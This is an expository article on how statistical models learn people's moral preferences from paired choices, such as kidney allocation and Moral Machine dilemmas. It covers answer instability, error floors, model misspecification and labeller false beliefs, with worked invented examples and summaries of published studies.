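# Errors in learned models of human moral preferences, and how people interpret unexpected machine choices

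## What is a learned model of moral preferences, and what counts as an error in one?

A learned model of moral preferences is a statistical model that researchers fit to people's moral judgements and use to predict their judgements on new cases. Some researchers build such models to study how people make moral choices. Others have proposed using them to guide decisions that people cannot make one by one, such as what a self-driving car does when its brakes fail, or which patients a kidney exchange should favour. The predictions are sometimes wrong. A machine's choice may surprise people even when the prediction behind it was right, and they may draw conclusions about the machine from that surprise.

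In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants in an online study which of two patients should get a kidney. They designed the pair so that four features favour each patient. Patient A has waited longer for a transplant (nine years against seven), could work more hours a week afterwards (40 against 30), is of normal weight while B is underweight, and has no convictions for serious violent crimes, while B has two. Patient B has more dependent children (four against two), would gain more years of life (fifteen against ten), is slightly less likely to reject the organ (1% against 2%), and drank no alcohol before the diagnosis, while A had one drink a day. A system that stands in for one of the participants has to predict which patient that person would choose.

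### From answers to predictions

Learning a model of someone's moral preferences starts with collecting their choices. Keswani and colleagues showed each participant 60 pairs of hypothetical patients in a session, most with randomly drawn features, and recorded which patient the participant picked. The next step, fitting, uses these choices to estimate how many years on a waiting list one child is worth, so participants don't have to state it themselves.

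A common tool for the fitting is the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. It relates the odds of choosing A over B to the differences between the two patients:

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{choose } A)}{P(\text{choose } B)} = \sum_F \beta_F \,(A_F - B_F)$$

A_F and B_F are the two patients' values on a feature F, such as years waited, and β_F is the weight that this person puts on that feature. The left-hand side is the log-odds of choosing A. It is zero when the two choices are equally likely, positive when A is more likely and negative when B is more likely. The fitting procedure searches for the weights that make the person's recorded answers most probable.

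Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two features matter and that a participant called Maria gives a weight of 0.5 to each year waited and 0.2 to each dependant. Patient A has waited two years longer than patient B but has two fewer dependants, so the sum is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6. The odds are e^0.6, or about 1.8 to 1, and the model gives a 65% chance that Maria picks A. Another participant, Tom, has the two weights swapped. His sum is 0.2 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.6, and the model gives a 65% chance that he picks B. If patient B had seven dependants instead of four, Maria's sum would be zero and the model would give a 50% chance that she picks either patient. Keswani and colleagues use the sum's distance from zero to measure how difficult a pair is for a given person.

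Predicting the answer for a new pair is then simple arithmetic, but acting on the prediction requires a further decision. A system that always goes with the likelier answer will choose A for Maria every time this pair comes up, although its model implies that she would pick B about one time in three. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues found in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) that people do change their answers when the same kidney question is repeated. A system that acts for a whole group also needs a way to get from many people's weights to a single choice.

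### Two early examples

The best-known source of such data is the Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016. In each session, visitors faced 13 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes had failed, and chose between two outcomes, each fatal to a different group. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the number, age, sex and social status of the people at risk and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an old one's. Participants were self-selected, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as the final word on what societies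 want.

According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Awad has said the original aim was purely descriptive. But several members of the same team also saw that the data could guide decisions. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) took 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million visitors, fitted a set of weights for each visitor (with a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model) and averaged all the sets into one. The system uses the average weights to score each option in a dilemma and chooses the option with the highest score. They average the weights beforehand because a car in an emergency has only a split second, which is too little time to evaluate a million separate models.

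In their main test, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model with a vote among the individual models on 3,000 dilemmas with two options each. The two picked the same winner 98.2% of the time, which shows that averaging loses little. It doesn't show whether the individual models were any good because, as the researchers acknowledge, they do not know what the 1.3 million visitors would have chosen together. There is some reason to doubt the individual models, since each visitor had supplied only about 14 comparisons. With simulated voters, whose true weights were known, the learned models picked the right winner in 84.3% of cases after 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% after 100. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) partly addresses this shortage by treating each person as a member of a group with shared norms, so that other people's answers help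 fill in what a short session leaves out.

Researchers still use the data. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits a Bradley-Terry model with 24 features to each country's answers and treats 137 countries as voters. It drops countries whose model reproduces less than half of the answers used to fit it, which is a lenient threshold because random guessing would get about half of two-way choices right.

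The second example is kidney exchange, which lets patients swap donors when their own willing donor's kidney does not suit them. An algorithm finds the set of swaps that gives the most transplants, but often several sets tie. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used surveyed values to break the ties. The researchers first asked 100 online workers which patient attributes an allocation policy morally ought or ought not to consider. The workers most often named age, health-related behaviour and general health as acceptable. The researchers then used these attributes to create eight patient profiles (30 or 70 years old, a rare or heavy drinker, healthy or with skin cancer in remission) and had 289 other workers choose between the two patients in each of the 28 possible pairs.

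From the 8,092 answers, they estimated a Bradley-Terry score p_i for each profile i. The chance that a respondent picks profile i over profile j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). This is the earlier formula with the logarithm of the score in place of the weighted sum. The young, healthy, rare drinker got a score of 1, the same patient with cancer in remission got 0.24, and the old, heavy-drinking patient with cancer got 0.003. In simulations of five years of daily matching, the ordinary algorithm matched about 62% of patients whatever their profile. The adapted algorithm matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom profile, and almost all of the difference was among patients whose blood types already made them hard to match.

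Noothigattu and colleagues rightly object to using these scores as weights. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, that does not mean saving the young patient is worth nine times as much. Freedman and colleagues had the same worry. They reran the simulation with evenly spaced scores in the same order and got nearly the same matches, so the sizes of the scores did little harm here. They could do a lot of harm in a system that weighed one favoured patient against two others. Freedman and colleagues ruled out that use because their survey had not asked about it, and they present their work as a proof of concept.

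Both examples describe each case using a short list of features that someone chose in advance. Later systems such as Delphi, a language model trained on people's verdicts about everyday situations, take plain text instead.

### Wrong by which standard?

A prediction can only be wrong relative to a standard, and there are at least three: the person's own answer, the majority's answer, and the right answer, if there is one.

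The car with failed brakes will kill a girl if it goes straight and an elderly man if it swerves. Paul, a hypothetical visitor to the Moral Machine, always has the car go straight, which Awad and colleagues mention as one of the simple rules visitors could adopt. A pooled model, which is a single model of many people's answers, predicts "spare the girl". That prediction is correct for the majority but wrong for Paul. A model of Paul alone would predict "straight on", which is correct for him but wrong for the majority. Neither result settles what the car ought to do. In 2017 the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving proposed prohibiting any distinction between potential victims by personal features such as age. If the commission was right, sparing the girl because she is young is a mistake, however many people prefer it.

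A person may give an answer that she would not defend. Freedman and colleagues point out that people often show racial and gender biases that they reject and would not want a machine to copy. A model that reproduces a biased answer matches the person's choice but not the one she would endorse. A prediction error is therefore best defined as a difference between the model's predicted choice and the choice the person makes or endorses. When the two differ, anyone who reports an error rate should say which one they used.

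One argument for the majority standard, suggested by Conitzer and colleagues and cited by Noothigattu and colleagues, is that combining many people's views could produce a system that is morally better than any one person, because individual moral mistakes cancel out. Averaging does not remove a bias that most people share, however. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) analyses the averaging method for two groups that can misreport their preferences to gain influence. It finds that whenever their strategies settle into a stable pattern (a pure strategy equilibrium), the majority group gets its way. For a member of the smaller group, a system that is always correct by the majority's standard could then be wrong whenever the two groups disagree.

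Philosophers have not agreed on the right answers to moral dilemmas, so Noothigattu and colleagues use society's aggregated opinion instead. Awad and colleagues are more cautious and write that public preferences should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of policy. This caution matters most when moral dilemmas are used as benchmarks, a practice that *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* discusses. Anyone who scores a machine by its agreement with Moral Machine visitors is treating the majority's answer as the right one, and still needs to show that the majority is right.

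### Mistakes about goals and mistakes about facts

The yardsticks don't show what went wrong inside the system. Badea and Artus (2021) divide the possible mistakes of an artificial moral agent into two kinds in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*. A mistake of intention concerns what the agent ought to do, either its goals or the limits on how it may pursue them. One of their examples is a machine that has to maximise something from a fixed weight of matter and uses the wrong sort of matter, such as the family cat. An instrumental mistake concerns facts and means, as when the agent has a false belief about the world or fails to foresee what its action will cause.

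In the kidney case, if the model underestimates the weight Maria gives to waiting time, the mistake is about goals. If the model counts criminal convictions when she thinks they should play no part, the mistake is about limits. If the weights are correct but the hospital's file has the wrong number of years for patient A, the mistake is instrumental. Any of these mistakes can send the kidney to the same wrong patient, but correcting the file won't fix incorrect weights.

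Badea and Artus argue from concepts and examples and report no experiment, but their distinction reveals a gap in the survey evidence. Surveys give respondents the facts as certain. In the Moral Machine, every character's identity and fate was known, which Awad and colleagues call technologically unrealistic. Error rates from such surveys therefore mostly reflect mistakes of intention, and a working system would also make instrumental mistakes. The two kinds of mistake can also overlap. Respondents may give lower priority to a patient with skin cancer in remission because they overestimate the danger, and the model will then treat their factual error as a value. Freedman and colleagues recommend giving whoever makes these judgements expert advice on such points.

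### Errors and surprises

An unexpected choice is a machine decision that differs from what an observer thought the machine would or should do. Both expected and unexpected choices can follow from correct or incorrect predictions, which gives four combinations. The invented cases here illustrate each combination with a system that acts on its prediction of Maria's choice.

| | The observer expected the choice | The observer did not expect the choice |
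|---|---|---|
| **Correct prediction** | One patient has waited longer, would gain more years and is less likely to reject the organ. The model predicts that patient and Maria picks the same one. | Patient A has waited two years longer and patient B has two more dependants. The model predicts A and Maria picks A. The observer had assumed that anyone would put the parent of four first. |
| **Incorrect prediction** | A 30-year-old and a 70-year-old need the kidney. A pooled model predicts the younger patient, as the observer would have guessed. Maria picks the older one, who has waited longer. | A clerk enters patient B's seven years of waiting as 70. The model predicts B and Maria picks A. The observer knows how she weighs waiting time and had expected A. |

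The error about the 70-year-old is the hardest to catch. The model and the observer make the same assumption about what people want, so only Maria can object, and only if someone asks her. Counting complaints is therefore a poor way to measure a system's errors. Complaints tend to miss cases where a person departs from a common pattern, and those are the cases where a pooled model is most likely to fail.

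A machine's choice can surprise people without being an error. Badea and Artus give the examples of AlphaGo and Libratus, which beat Go champions and poker professionals with strategies that surprised them. In those games, the final score showed who had been right. Moral choices seldom have a score to check them against, and an observer may also object to a choice because she holds machines to a different standard from people. Awad and colleagues warn that if policymakers follow the German proposal and give children no special status, they should expect a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children in a dilemma, even though the car has followed its rules. An onlooker who sees only the outcome cannot tell whether the car followed its rules or misjudged what people want.

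## How far can anyone's moral judgements be predicted, given that people change their answers?

Maria doesn't always pick the same patient when she is asked the same question, so even a model with exactly the right weights for her will sometimes predict the wrong one. Researchers can only measure how much this inconsistency limits any model's accuracy by repeating questions, and most studies that fit models of moral preferences ask each question only once.

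### Asking the same question again

Boerstler and colleagues showed online participants 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the sides and the order of the features shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The researchers designed three of the six to be easy and three to divide opinion. They recruited only 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, and analysed the 19 and 52 who answered at least half of the 600 questions.

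Response stability is the share of times a person gives their most frequent answer to a repeated case. It runs from 50%, for someone who picks each patient equally often, to 100%. It averaged about 99% on the easy pairs in both studies, 86–88% on the three divisive pairs in the second study, and 90% on the only pair in the first study that really divided people. Boerstler and colleagues report that people changed around 10–18% of their answers on controversial cases, although their averages for individual cases range from 10% to 14%. Some people split their answers to a divisive pair evenly, while 5 of the 52 participants in the second study never changed an answer on any of the six pairs.

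Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people change their answers. In the second study, a window asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back to correct it less than 2% of the time. People also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one divisive pair). The number of differences between the patients didn't explain much either, since the patients in one of the easy pairs differed on all five features. The gap between the patients' scores, calculated from a person's own fitted weights, was a better predictor. People were more likely to waver when the gap was small (the correlation between the gap and stability was 0.54 on the divisive pairs). This is a problem for anyone fitting a model, because close cases reveal the most about a person's weights but get the least reliable answers.

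Keswani and colleagues repeated the exercise with many more people. Their results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid responses in at least three of five sessions. Each session showed six repeated pairs twice, so these participants saw each pair six to ten times. In two of the pairs, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In another two, two features favoured each patient, and in the last two, four did. The pair in which patient A has waited nine years and patient B seven is one of the last two. On average, participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so least often when one patient was favoured by seven features.

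These percentages do not describe moral questions in general. The researchers picked the six pairs from 17 candidates after a pilot with 67 people, partly because the pairs covered a wide range of disagreement. They used easy moral questions, such as whether to give a kidney to someone certain to reject it, as attention checks, and discarded any session in which a participant got one wrong. Boerstler's 1% is probably a better guide for easy questions.

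### The error floor

Suppose Maria gives her usual answer to a case with probability s, independently each time she sees it. A model that always predicts her usual answer is wrong whenever she departs from it, which happens with probability 1 − s. To see whether another predictor could do better, let it name her usual answer with probability q and the other answer the rest of the time. Its error rate is

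$$q(1-s) + (1-q)s = (1-s) + (1-q)(2s-1)$$

Because s is at least one half, the last term is never negative, and it is zero when q = 1. The error floor is therefore 1 − s, and no predictor of single answers can have a lower error. If Maria gives her usual answer 90% of the time, the floor is 10%.

Maria's answers agree with each other less often than a perfect model agrees with them. Two of her answers agree if both are the usual one or both are the unusual one, which has probability s² + (1 − s)². For s = 0.9, that is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%, so she contradicts herself 18% of the time, while a perfect model contradicts her only 10% of the time. The model does better because it always predicts her usual answer, whereas any single earlier answer of hers may have been an unusual one. This requires no special insight into her values. A model that matches a person as well as she matches herself may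 therefore still have room to improve.

| Chance of the usual answer (s) | Error floor | Two answers agree | Majority of three answers is the usual one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 82% | 97% |
| 86% | 14% | 76% | 95% |
| 80% | 20% | 68% | 90% |
| 60% | 40% | 52% | 65% |

The first row is close to the easy pairs that Boerstler and colleagues used, and the third row is close to their most divisive pairs. The 80% row matches the upper end of Keswani's range.

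Measured stability slightly overstates how consistent people are when they waver a lot. Someone who saw a case six times and tossed a coin each time would score about 66% on average, because one patient would usually be chosen more often by chance. The error floor on the hardest cases may therefore be a little higher than the published figures suggest. The derivation also assumes that Maria's answers are independent. If she switches to patient B and stays there, a predictor that knows her latest answer can achieve an error rate below 1 − s.

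This error floor applies only to predictions of what Maria will say on a given occasion. A model judged against her usual answer could in principle make no errors.

### What instability does to the models

Changed answers also affect the fitting. To measure this, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session of each participant and compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs. Model stability is the agreement between two such models, corrected for chance:

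$$\frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

Two models that agree on 80% of pairs, where chance alone would give 50%, score 0.6. The scores fell as the time between sessions grew, but only weakly (a correlation of −0.12).

Models fitted to the same person's answers in different sessions can disagree even if the person hasn't changed. Boerstler and colleagues checked this with a simulated participant who always followed one fixed rule. In the second study's version, the kidney went to whoever had waited longer, then to whoever had more elderly dependants if the waits were equal, and so on through a list of priorities. Models fitted to different sessions of this simulated participant agreed about 88% of the time. Models of the same real participant agreed about 80% of the time, and models of two different people about 74%. So more than half of the disagreement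 between a real person's session models would also appear for someone whose rule never changed, because sixty answers are too few to determine a model precisely. The comparison is rough, since a strict order of priorities may be harder or easier to fit than the rules people actually use.

Keswani and colleagues then divided their participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups:

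| Participants | Repeated answers | Session models | Change across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 | Stable | Stable | Began with fairly simple models and relied more and more on their most important feature |
| 49 | Stable | Unstable | Simplified in the same way from a more complex start |
| 55 | Unstable | Stable | Kept using many features, with little change |
| 153 | Unstable | Unstable | Used the most features and kept changing their weights |

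They trained two kinds of neural network on each person's answers separately, one of them a more flexible version of the Bradley-Terry model. They also trained GPT-2, a small, early language model, on half of everyone's answers pooled together. The Bradley-Terry network's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For GPT-2, the gap was only 5 points. GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks in every group, however, so its smaller gap is not an advantage of pooling. The gap is probably small because a pooled model misses much of what is particular to each person, and so gains less when a person is consistent.

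Some of the 16 points must come from the error floor, but nobody can say how many. The least stable participants also took more features into account, which makes their weights harder to learn from the same number of answers. Only six pairs were repeated, so the floor for the other pairs is unknown.

When Keswani and colleagues trained a network on one session and tested it on later ones, its error for the least stable group rose with the number of questions since training. The increase was significant for models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions, and just short of significant for the second. It was smaller in the other groups.

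### Noise or a change of mind?

Suppose Maria sees the same pair five times. She might answer A, A, B, B, B or A, B, A, B, B. Her response stability is 60% in both cases because the measure ignores order, but the first series looks like a change of mind and the second like wavering. Predicting that she will repeat her previous answer gets three of the four later answers right in the first series and one of four in the second.

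Even a clean switch can have different causes. Maria may have moved to patient B after thinking harder about the four children, or she may have been tired and stopped reading after the line about dependants. Keswani and colleagues call a change legitimate if it comes from a real development in someone's moral reasoning. They want a model to reflect legitimate changes, but not changes caused by fatigue or inattention.

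The best evidence that most short-term changes do not result from careful thought is Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022). They presented six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five, and asked whether the agent should do it. The same people answered three times, six to eight days apart (288 completed two rounds and 241 all three). Within the first week, 14% of answers crossed the midpoint of the seven-point scale. These reversals were rarely small, averaging 3.6 points.

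A judgement that had reversed once had about five times the odds of reversing again a week later, as one would expect if some judgements are less settled than others. If people had reversed their answers for reasons, the new answers should mostly have lasted. Participants who reported changing their minds after thinking or talking about the dilemmas accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Scores for open-minded thinking did not predict who would reverse.

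Self-reports are weak evidence, though, since people can revise a view without noticing. The answers also became slightly more stable, with the correlation between rounds rising from 0.66 to 0.74. Some people may have been working out what they thought, or they may just have remembered their earlier answers.

Random noise does not explain all the change in Keswani's data. The agreement between two session models fell as the gap between the sessions grew from two days to eight. If people had only wavered around fixed weights, the gap would have made no difference. Two of the groups also steadily simplified their decisions. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have discovered what mattered to them, or may have got tired of weighing eight features sixty times. When asked at the end, the participants with stable answers still named more features as important than their choices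 reflected. This slightly supports the tiredness explanation, but the difference between groups was only borderline significant.

Over a week or two, most changed answers look like random variation around a person's leaning, plus a small drift. The pattern could well be different over longer periods. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show what caused the drift, and they call for data on people's reasons.

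The answer matters because each reading gives the model a different target:

- If the changes are noise, the target is the person's usual answer, and the remedy is to ask several times. With s = 0.9, a majority of three answers finds the usual one 97% of the time. With s = 0.6 it does so only 65% of the time, so repetition helps least where people waver most.
- If the person has changed her mind, the target is her current view. Old answers then mislead, and the model should give recent ones more weight.
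- If she simplified because she was tired, the earlier answers are the better guide, and giving recent ones more weight makes the model worse.
- If she has not yet formed a view, there may be no target to find. Keswani and colleagues suggest showing such people more cases.

People may change their answers because they are indifferent between the options. Someone who thinks two patients have equal claims may pick A on Monday and B on Thursday without any inconsistency in her principles. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients themselves care which of them is chosen, so a model should still represent her indifference.

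### Letting people reconsider

One way to avoid the dispute is to let people revise their own answers. *Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 conference study, did this in its main experiment, where 1,313 participants judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale and later judged them again. In the second round, one group again saw the cases separately, and a second group saw each pair together on one screen. A third group also saw each pair together, along with their first answers and a question about whether those answers were consistent.

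In the first round, 62% of the paired answers were inconsistent, meaning they differed by at least one point. In the second round, people reduced 63% of these inconsistencies and removed 46% entirely. Some reduction would happen by chance, because answers that start far apart have more room to move together. But the average inconsistency over all participants also fell, from 5.2 to 3.2 on a scale of 0 to 25, and random changes in answers would not lower that average. The fall was larger when people saw the cases together (5.1 to 3.0) than when they saw them separately (5.1 to 3.7). Adding the explicit question made no significant further difference.

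The study measured consistency between similar cases within one short online experiment. It is not known whether the revised answers would be more stable a week later. People can also become consistent by extending a mistake from one case to the other. Even so, an answer that someone has reconsidered next to a similar case is better evidence of what she endorses than an answer she gave once, in isolation. Only asking people to confirm their answers seems to achieve much less, judging by how rarely Boerstler's participants went back. If reconsidered answers prove more stable, they would also lower the error floor.

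### Survey answers and real choices

All of these studies compare answers to imagined cases with other such answers. A model could predict these answers perfectly and still be wrong about what people would do in a real case.

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, put 192 students, one at a time, in front of two cages wired to a shock machine. One cage held five mice and the other held one. After 20 seconds the five mice would receive a painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. The students learned only afterwards that no mouse was shocked. Another 83 students read a description of the set-up and said what they would do. They were about twice as likely to say they would not press the button as the students facing real cages were to leave it unpressed. Both groups had rated ten standard dilemmas beforehand.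 Those ratings predicted the imagined choice but not the real one, although they predicted how much doubt and discomfort students felt about the real one.

The paper drew four commentaries. Evans and Brandt made the most damaging statistical point, which was that a significant association in one group and a non-significant one in another do not show a significant difference between the groups. They tested for that difference directly and found no significant difference. In their reply, Bostyn and Arne Roets (2019) conceded that the study was too small to settle this, as it had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. Plunkett and Greene combined the students' ratings differently and found a borderline association with real choices. Colman, Gold and Pulford suspected that the deception had made students sceptical, but the results held when Bostyn and Roets left out the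 most sceptical ones. The commentaries weaken the claim that surveys predict nothing about real choices, but the shift in the overall rate does not depend on Evans and Brandt's test.

Other studies had similar results. According to Bostyn and colleagues, *What we say and what we do* (2012) found people more willing to harm others for money in reality than in a hypothetical, and *Virtual Morality* (2016) suggests that people are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several in virtual reality than on paper. The setting of a hypothetical dilemma can also affect judgements. When Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) moved the structure of a trolley problem into a more familiar context in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, the effect of the agent's role on people's judgements reversed.

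*Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes the evidence that dilemma answers predict behaviour as rather mixed, and attributes this partly to studies that measure each with a single observation. Single observations are hard to predict because of the error floor. If a student facing the cages would press the button on eight days out of ten, even someone who knew this would predict her choice wrongly on the other two.

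*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a preprint of a larger study by Bostyn's group, addresses several of these problems. Its 794 participants had to choose between letting two people receive a real, painful shock and giving it to a third person instead. This time, answers to traditional dilemmas did "moderately predict" the choices. Each participant faced the decision twice, and about a third switched the second time. Their main reason was to spread the harm fairly, so that the same people would not suffer twice.

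A person who switches like this has applied one principle consistently to a changed situation, though the usual measure counts her as unstable. A Bradley-Terry model, which scores each pair on its own, would treat her second choice as noise unless someone added a feature for who had already been harmed. Similarly, a person deciding who gets a kidney may favour an older patient after seeing three others lose out, but a survey of unconnected pairs would not capture that preference.

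The difference between imagined and real choices is also harder to fix than wavering. Asking people more often brings a model closer to their usual survey answer, but doesn't correct the model if they would act differently in real life. Whether this matters depends on what the model is for. A developer who wants to forecast how drivers will behave in an emergency needs data on behaviour. A hospital that wants a fair rule for allocating kidneys has less reason to copy what people do when they have 20 seconds to decide, and may prefer what they say after reflection. However, the people surveyed had nothing at stake, and Boerstler and colleagues warn that doctors or kidney patients might give different answers and might waver more or less often.

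## Which errors does the model add to those of the people it learns from?

Even a perfect model of Maria would miss the answers on which she departs from her usual choice. Real models make further errors because they rely on assumptions about how people choose, what people know and how alike they are. If an assumption is false, collecting more answers does not correct the errors it causes, although it does average out people's occasional departures from their usual choices.

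### The wrong form of choice rule

In the weighted sum from the first section, the fourth dependant adds as much to a patient's score as the first, but many people don't choose that way. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) draws on an earlier interview study in which some participants considered whether a patient had any dependants, but not how many. Others counted how many features favoured each patient, a shortcut known as tallying.

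Suppose an invented participant, Nadia, gives 0.5 points for each year waited and a single bonus of 1 point to any patient with dependants, whether one or four. If patients with zero to four dependants are equally common, the straight line that best fits her bonus rises by 0.2 points per dependant. A weighted sum with that slope gets both of these pairs wrong:

| Pair (patient A has waited one year longer) | Nadia's own rule | Weighted sum |
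|---|---|---|
| A has no dependants, B has one | B leads by 0.5 | A leads by 0.3 |
| A has one dependant, B has four | A leads by 0.5 | B leads by 0.1 |

The slope is too shallow for the first dependant and too steep for the others. Asking Nadia another thousand questions would only make the estimate of 0.2 more precise. This error is called misspecification, a mismatch between the form a model assumes for human choice and how people actually choose.

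Cousins and colleagues propose a model with two steps. The first step edits each feature with a function h_F that the model learns from the person's answers, and the second adds up the differences as before:

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{choose } A)}{P(\text{choose } B)} = \sum_F \left[ h_F(A_F) - h_F(B_F) \right]$$

If every h_F is a straight line, this form is the old weighted sum. But h_F can be a step (no dependants versus any), a curve that flattens out, or zero for a feature the person ignores. The function for one feature may also depend on the value of another. The researchers show that this form follows from a few simple conditions. One is that swapping the two patients' positions on the screen should not change the choice.

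The two-step model was tested on participants from Boerstler's two studies, 15 from one and 40 from the other. It was trained on 70% of each person's answers and predicted the rest with 90% accuracy in both studies. A weighted sum, fitted by logistic regression, was 90% accurate in the first and 89% in the second. The gain for real people was therefore between zero and one percentage point, which is small next to the variation of about five points around each average.

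The gain was larger for five simulated decision-makers who followed rules taken from the interviews. The two-step model reached 89% and the weighted sum 85%, but a standard method that fits a curve to each feature reached 88%, so most of the improvement came from no longer requiring straight lines. On real participants, the curve-fitting method reached 84% and the weighted sum 87%, perhaps because the curve-fitting method was too flexible for the number of answers available. The two-step model is less flexible because it requires each function to go only up or only down.

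Straight lines may do so well because the choice in most pairs doesn't depend on the exact shape of the rule. Nadia's two pairs are close calls, but when the patients differ more, a line and a step usually lead to the same choice. Some of the remaining 10% must also be the error floor, which no choice rule can remove. For example, one simulated decision-maker gives a point for each of three features and then adds random noise. When the patients differ by one point, the noise makes it pick the lower-scoring patient 16% of the time.

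The stronger argument for the two-step model is that a person can check it. For one participant, it showed that having one dependant rather than none mattered far more than having two rather than one, and that years of life gained counted only if the patient had no dependants. The weighted sum predicted this person's choices almost as well (76% against 78%) but revealed neither pattern. When there is no right answer to test a model against, it is useful for people to be able to say "that isn't how I decide". Cousins and colleagues leave to future studies whether users understand and trust the learned rules.

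They also acknowledge that real people sometimes violate the model's conditions. For example, someone might favour whichever patient appears on the left, and the model cannot represent that preference. This inability is a fault if the model is meant to forecast that person's answers, but probably an advantage if it is meant to represent the choices the person would endorse.

### Wrong assumptions about what people saw or believed

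A model with the right choice rule can still infer the wrong preferences if it is mistaken about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a robot that watches someone buy peanuts. The shop has an expensive pack in flashy wrapping and a cheap, dull pack with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. The robot assumes she compared both and concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

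In an example with invented numbers, the robot at first thinks the shopper is equally likely to care about value or packaging. It assumes she sees both packs, and expects her to choose the flashy one 10% of the time if she cares about value and 90% if she cares about packaging. After she buys the flashy pack, the robot is 90% sure she cares about packaging. But she saw only that pack and would have bought it either way, so the robot should have stayed at 50%.

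Some of these mistakes do no harm. Freedman, Shah and Dragan simulated people demonstrating routes across grids with patches of lava, and gave the robot a wrong list of the routes each person could have taken. They measured regret, which is how much worse the robot satisfied the person's true preferences than a robot with the correct list.

| The robot's list of routes | Was the best route open to the person? | Mean regret |
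|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
| Overlaps with the real options | Yes | 0.00 |
| Too long | No | 0.23 |
| Overlaps with the real options | No | 2.06 |

The first two rows cancel out exactly, and the researchers prove that they must under the conditions of the simulation. The last row is far worse because the person's choice can be the worst route on the robot's list, which leads the robot to infer the opposite of what she wants. The median regret was zero in every row, so the high average comes from a few cases of large regret (up to 24.7). The peanut robot makes the same kind of mistake, because the only pack the shopper saw was the worse of the two on its list.

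In a survey, both options are on the screen, so the model is less likely to be wrong about the options, but it can still be wrong about what the person took in. If a tired participant reads only three of the eight lines about each patient, the model will give the other five features no weight, even if they matter to her.

People can also act on false beliefs. In an essay on learning values from behaviour, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café without knowing it has closed. A model that assumes she knew will infer that she wanted a walk rather than a drink.

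Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, looked for this effect in people's ratings of a robot that fetches coffee. In the rain, the robot can either get wet or hold an umbrella and risk spilling the coffee. One group of online participants saw a humanoid robot and another saw a robot on wheels. The researchers had set the humanoid to spill less, but participants expected it to spill more (3.58 against 2.92 on a five-point scale). They also minded more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83).

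Gong and Zhang then inferred these preferences from the participants' ratings of seven demonstrations. When they estimated beliefs and preferences together, they correctly found that people cared more about keeping the humanoid dry, but they found the opposite when they assumed people knew the true spill rates. For example, someone might give trips with an umbrella a low rating because she expects a spill. A model that assumes she knows spills are rare may infer that she doesn't care about the rain. The study shows that such a reversal can happen, but 12 valid responses per group are too few to estimate how often it does.

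False beliefs about a machine's abilities also matter in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the machine on people's comparisons. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. Someone who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the trained car drives less than perfectly, it may follow her preference and fall off the cliff.

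Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the loss in the trained machine's performance is at most δ / (1 − γ). Here δ is the largest gap between the value the labeller gives an action and the value she would give it if she held the most useful belief about the machine. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later outcomes count. The loss is at most ten times δ when γ = 0.9, and at most a hundred times δ when γ = 0.99. The most useful belief is usually that the machine is about as good as training can make it, rather than perfect.

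Their simulations mostly agree with this. On a small grid with cliffs, an agent that moved at random half the time scored −7.4 when the simulated labeller knew this and −8.5 when the labeller assumed perfect control. The exception was an agent that moved at random 10% of the time, which scored higher with a labeller who assumed perfect control (3.1) than with one who knew about the random moves (1.5).

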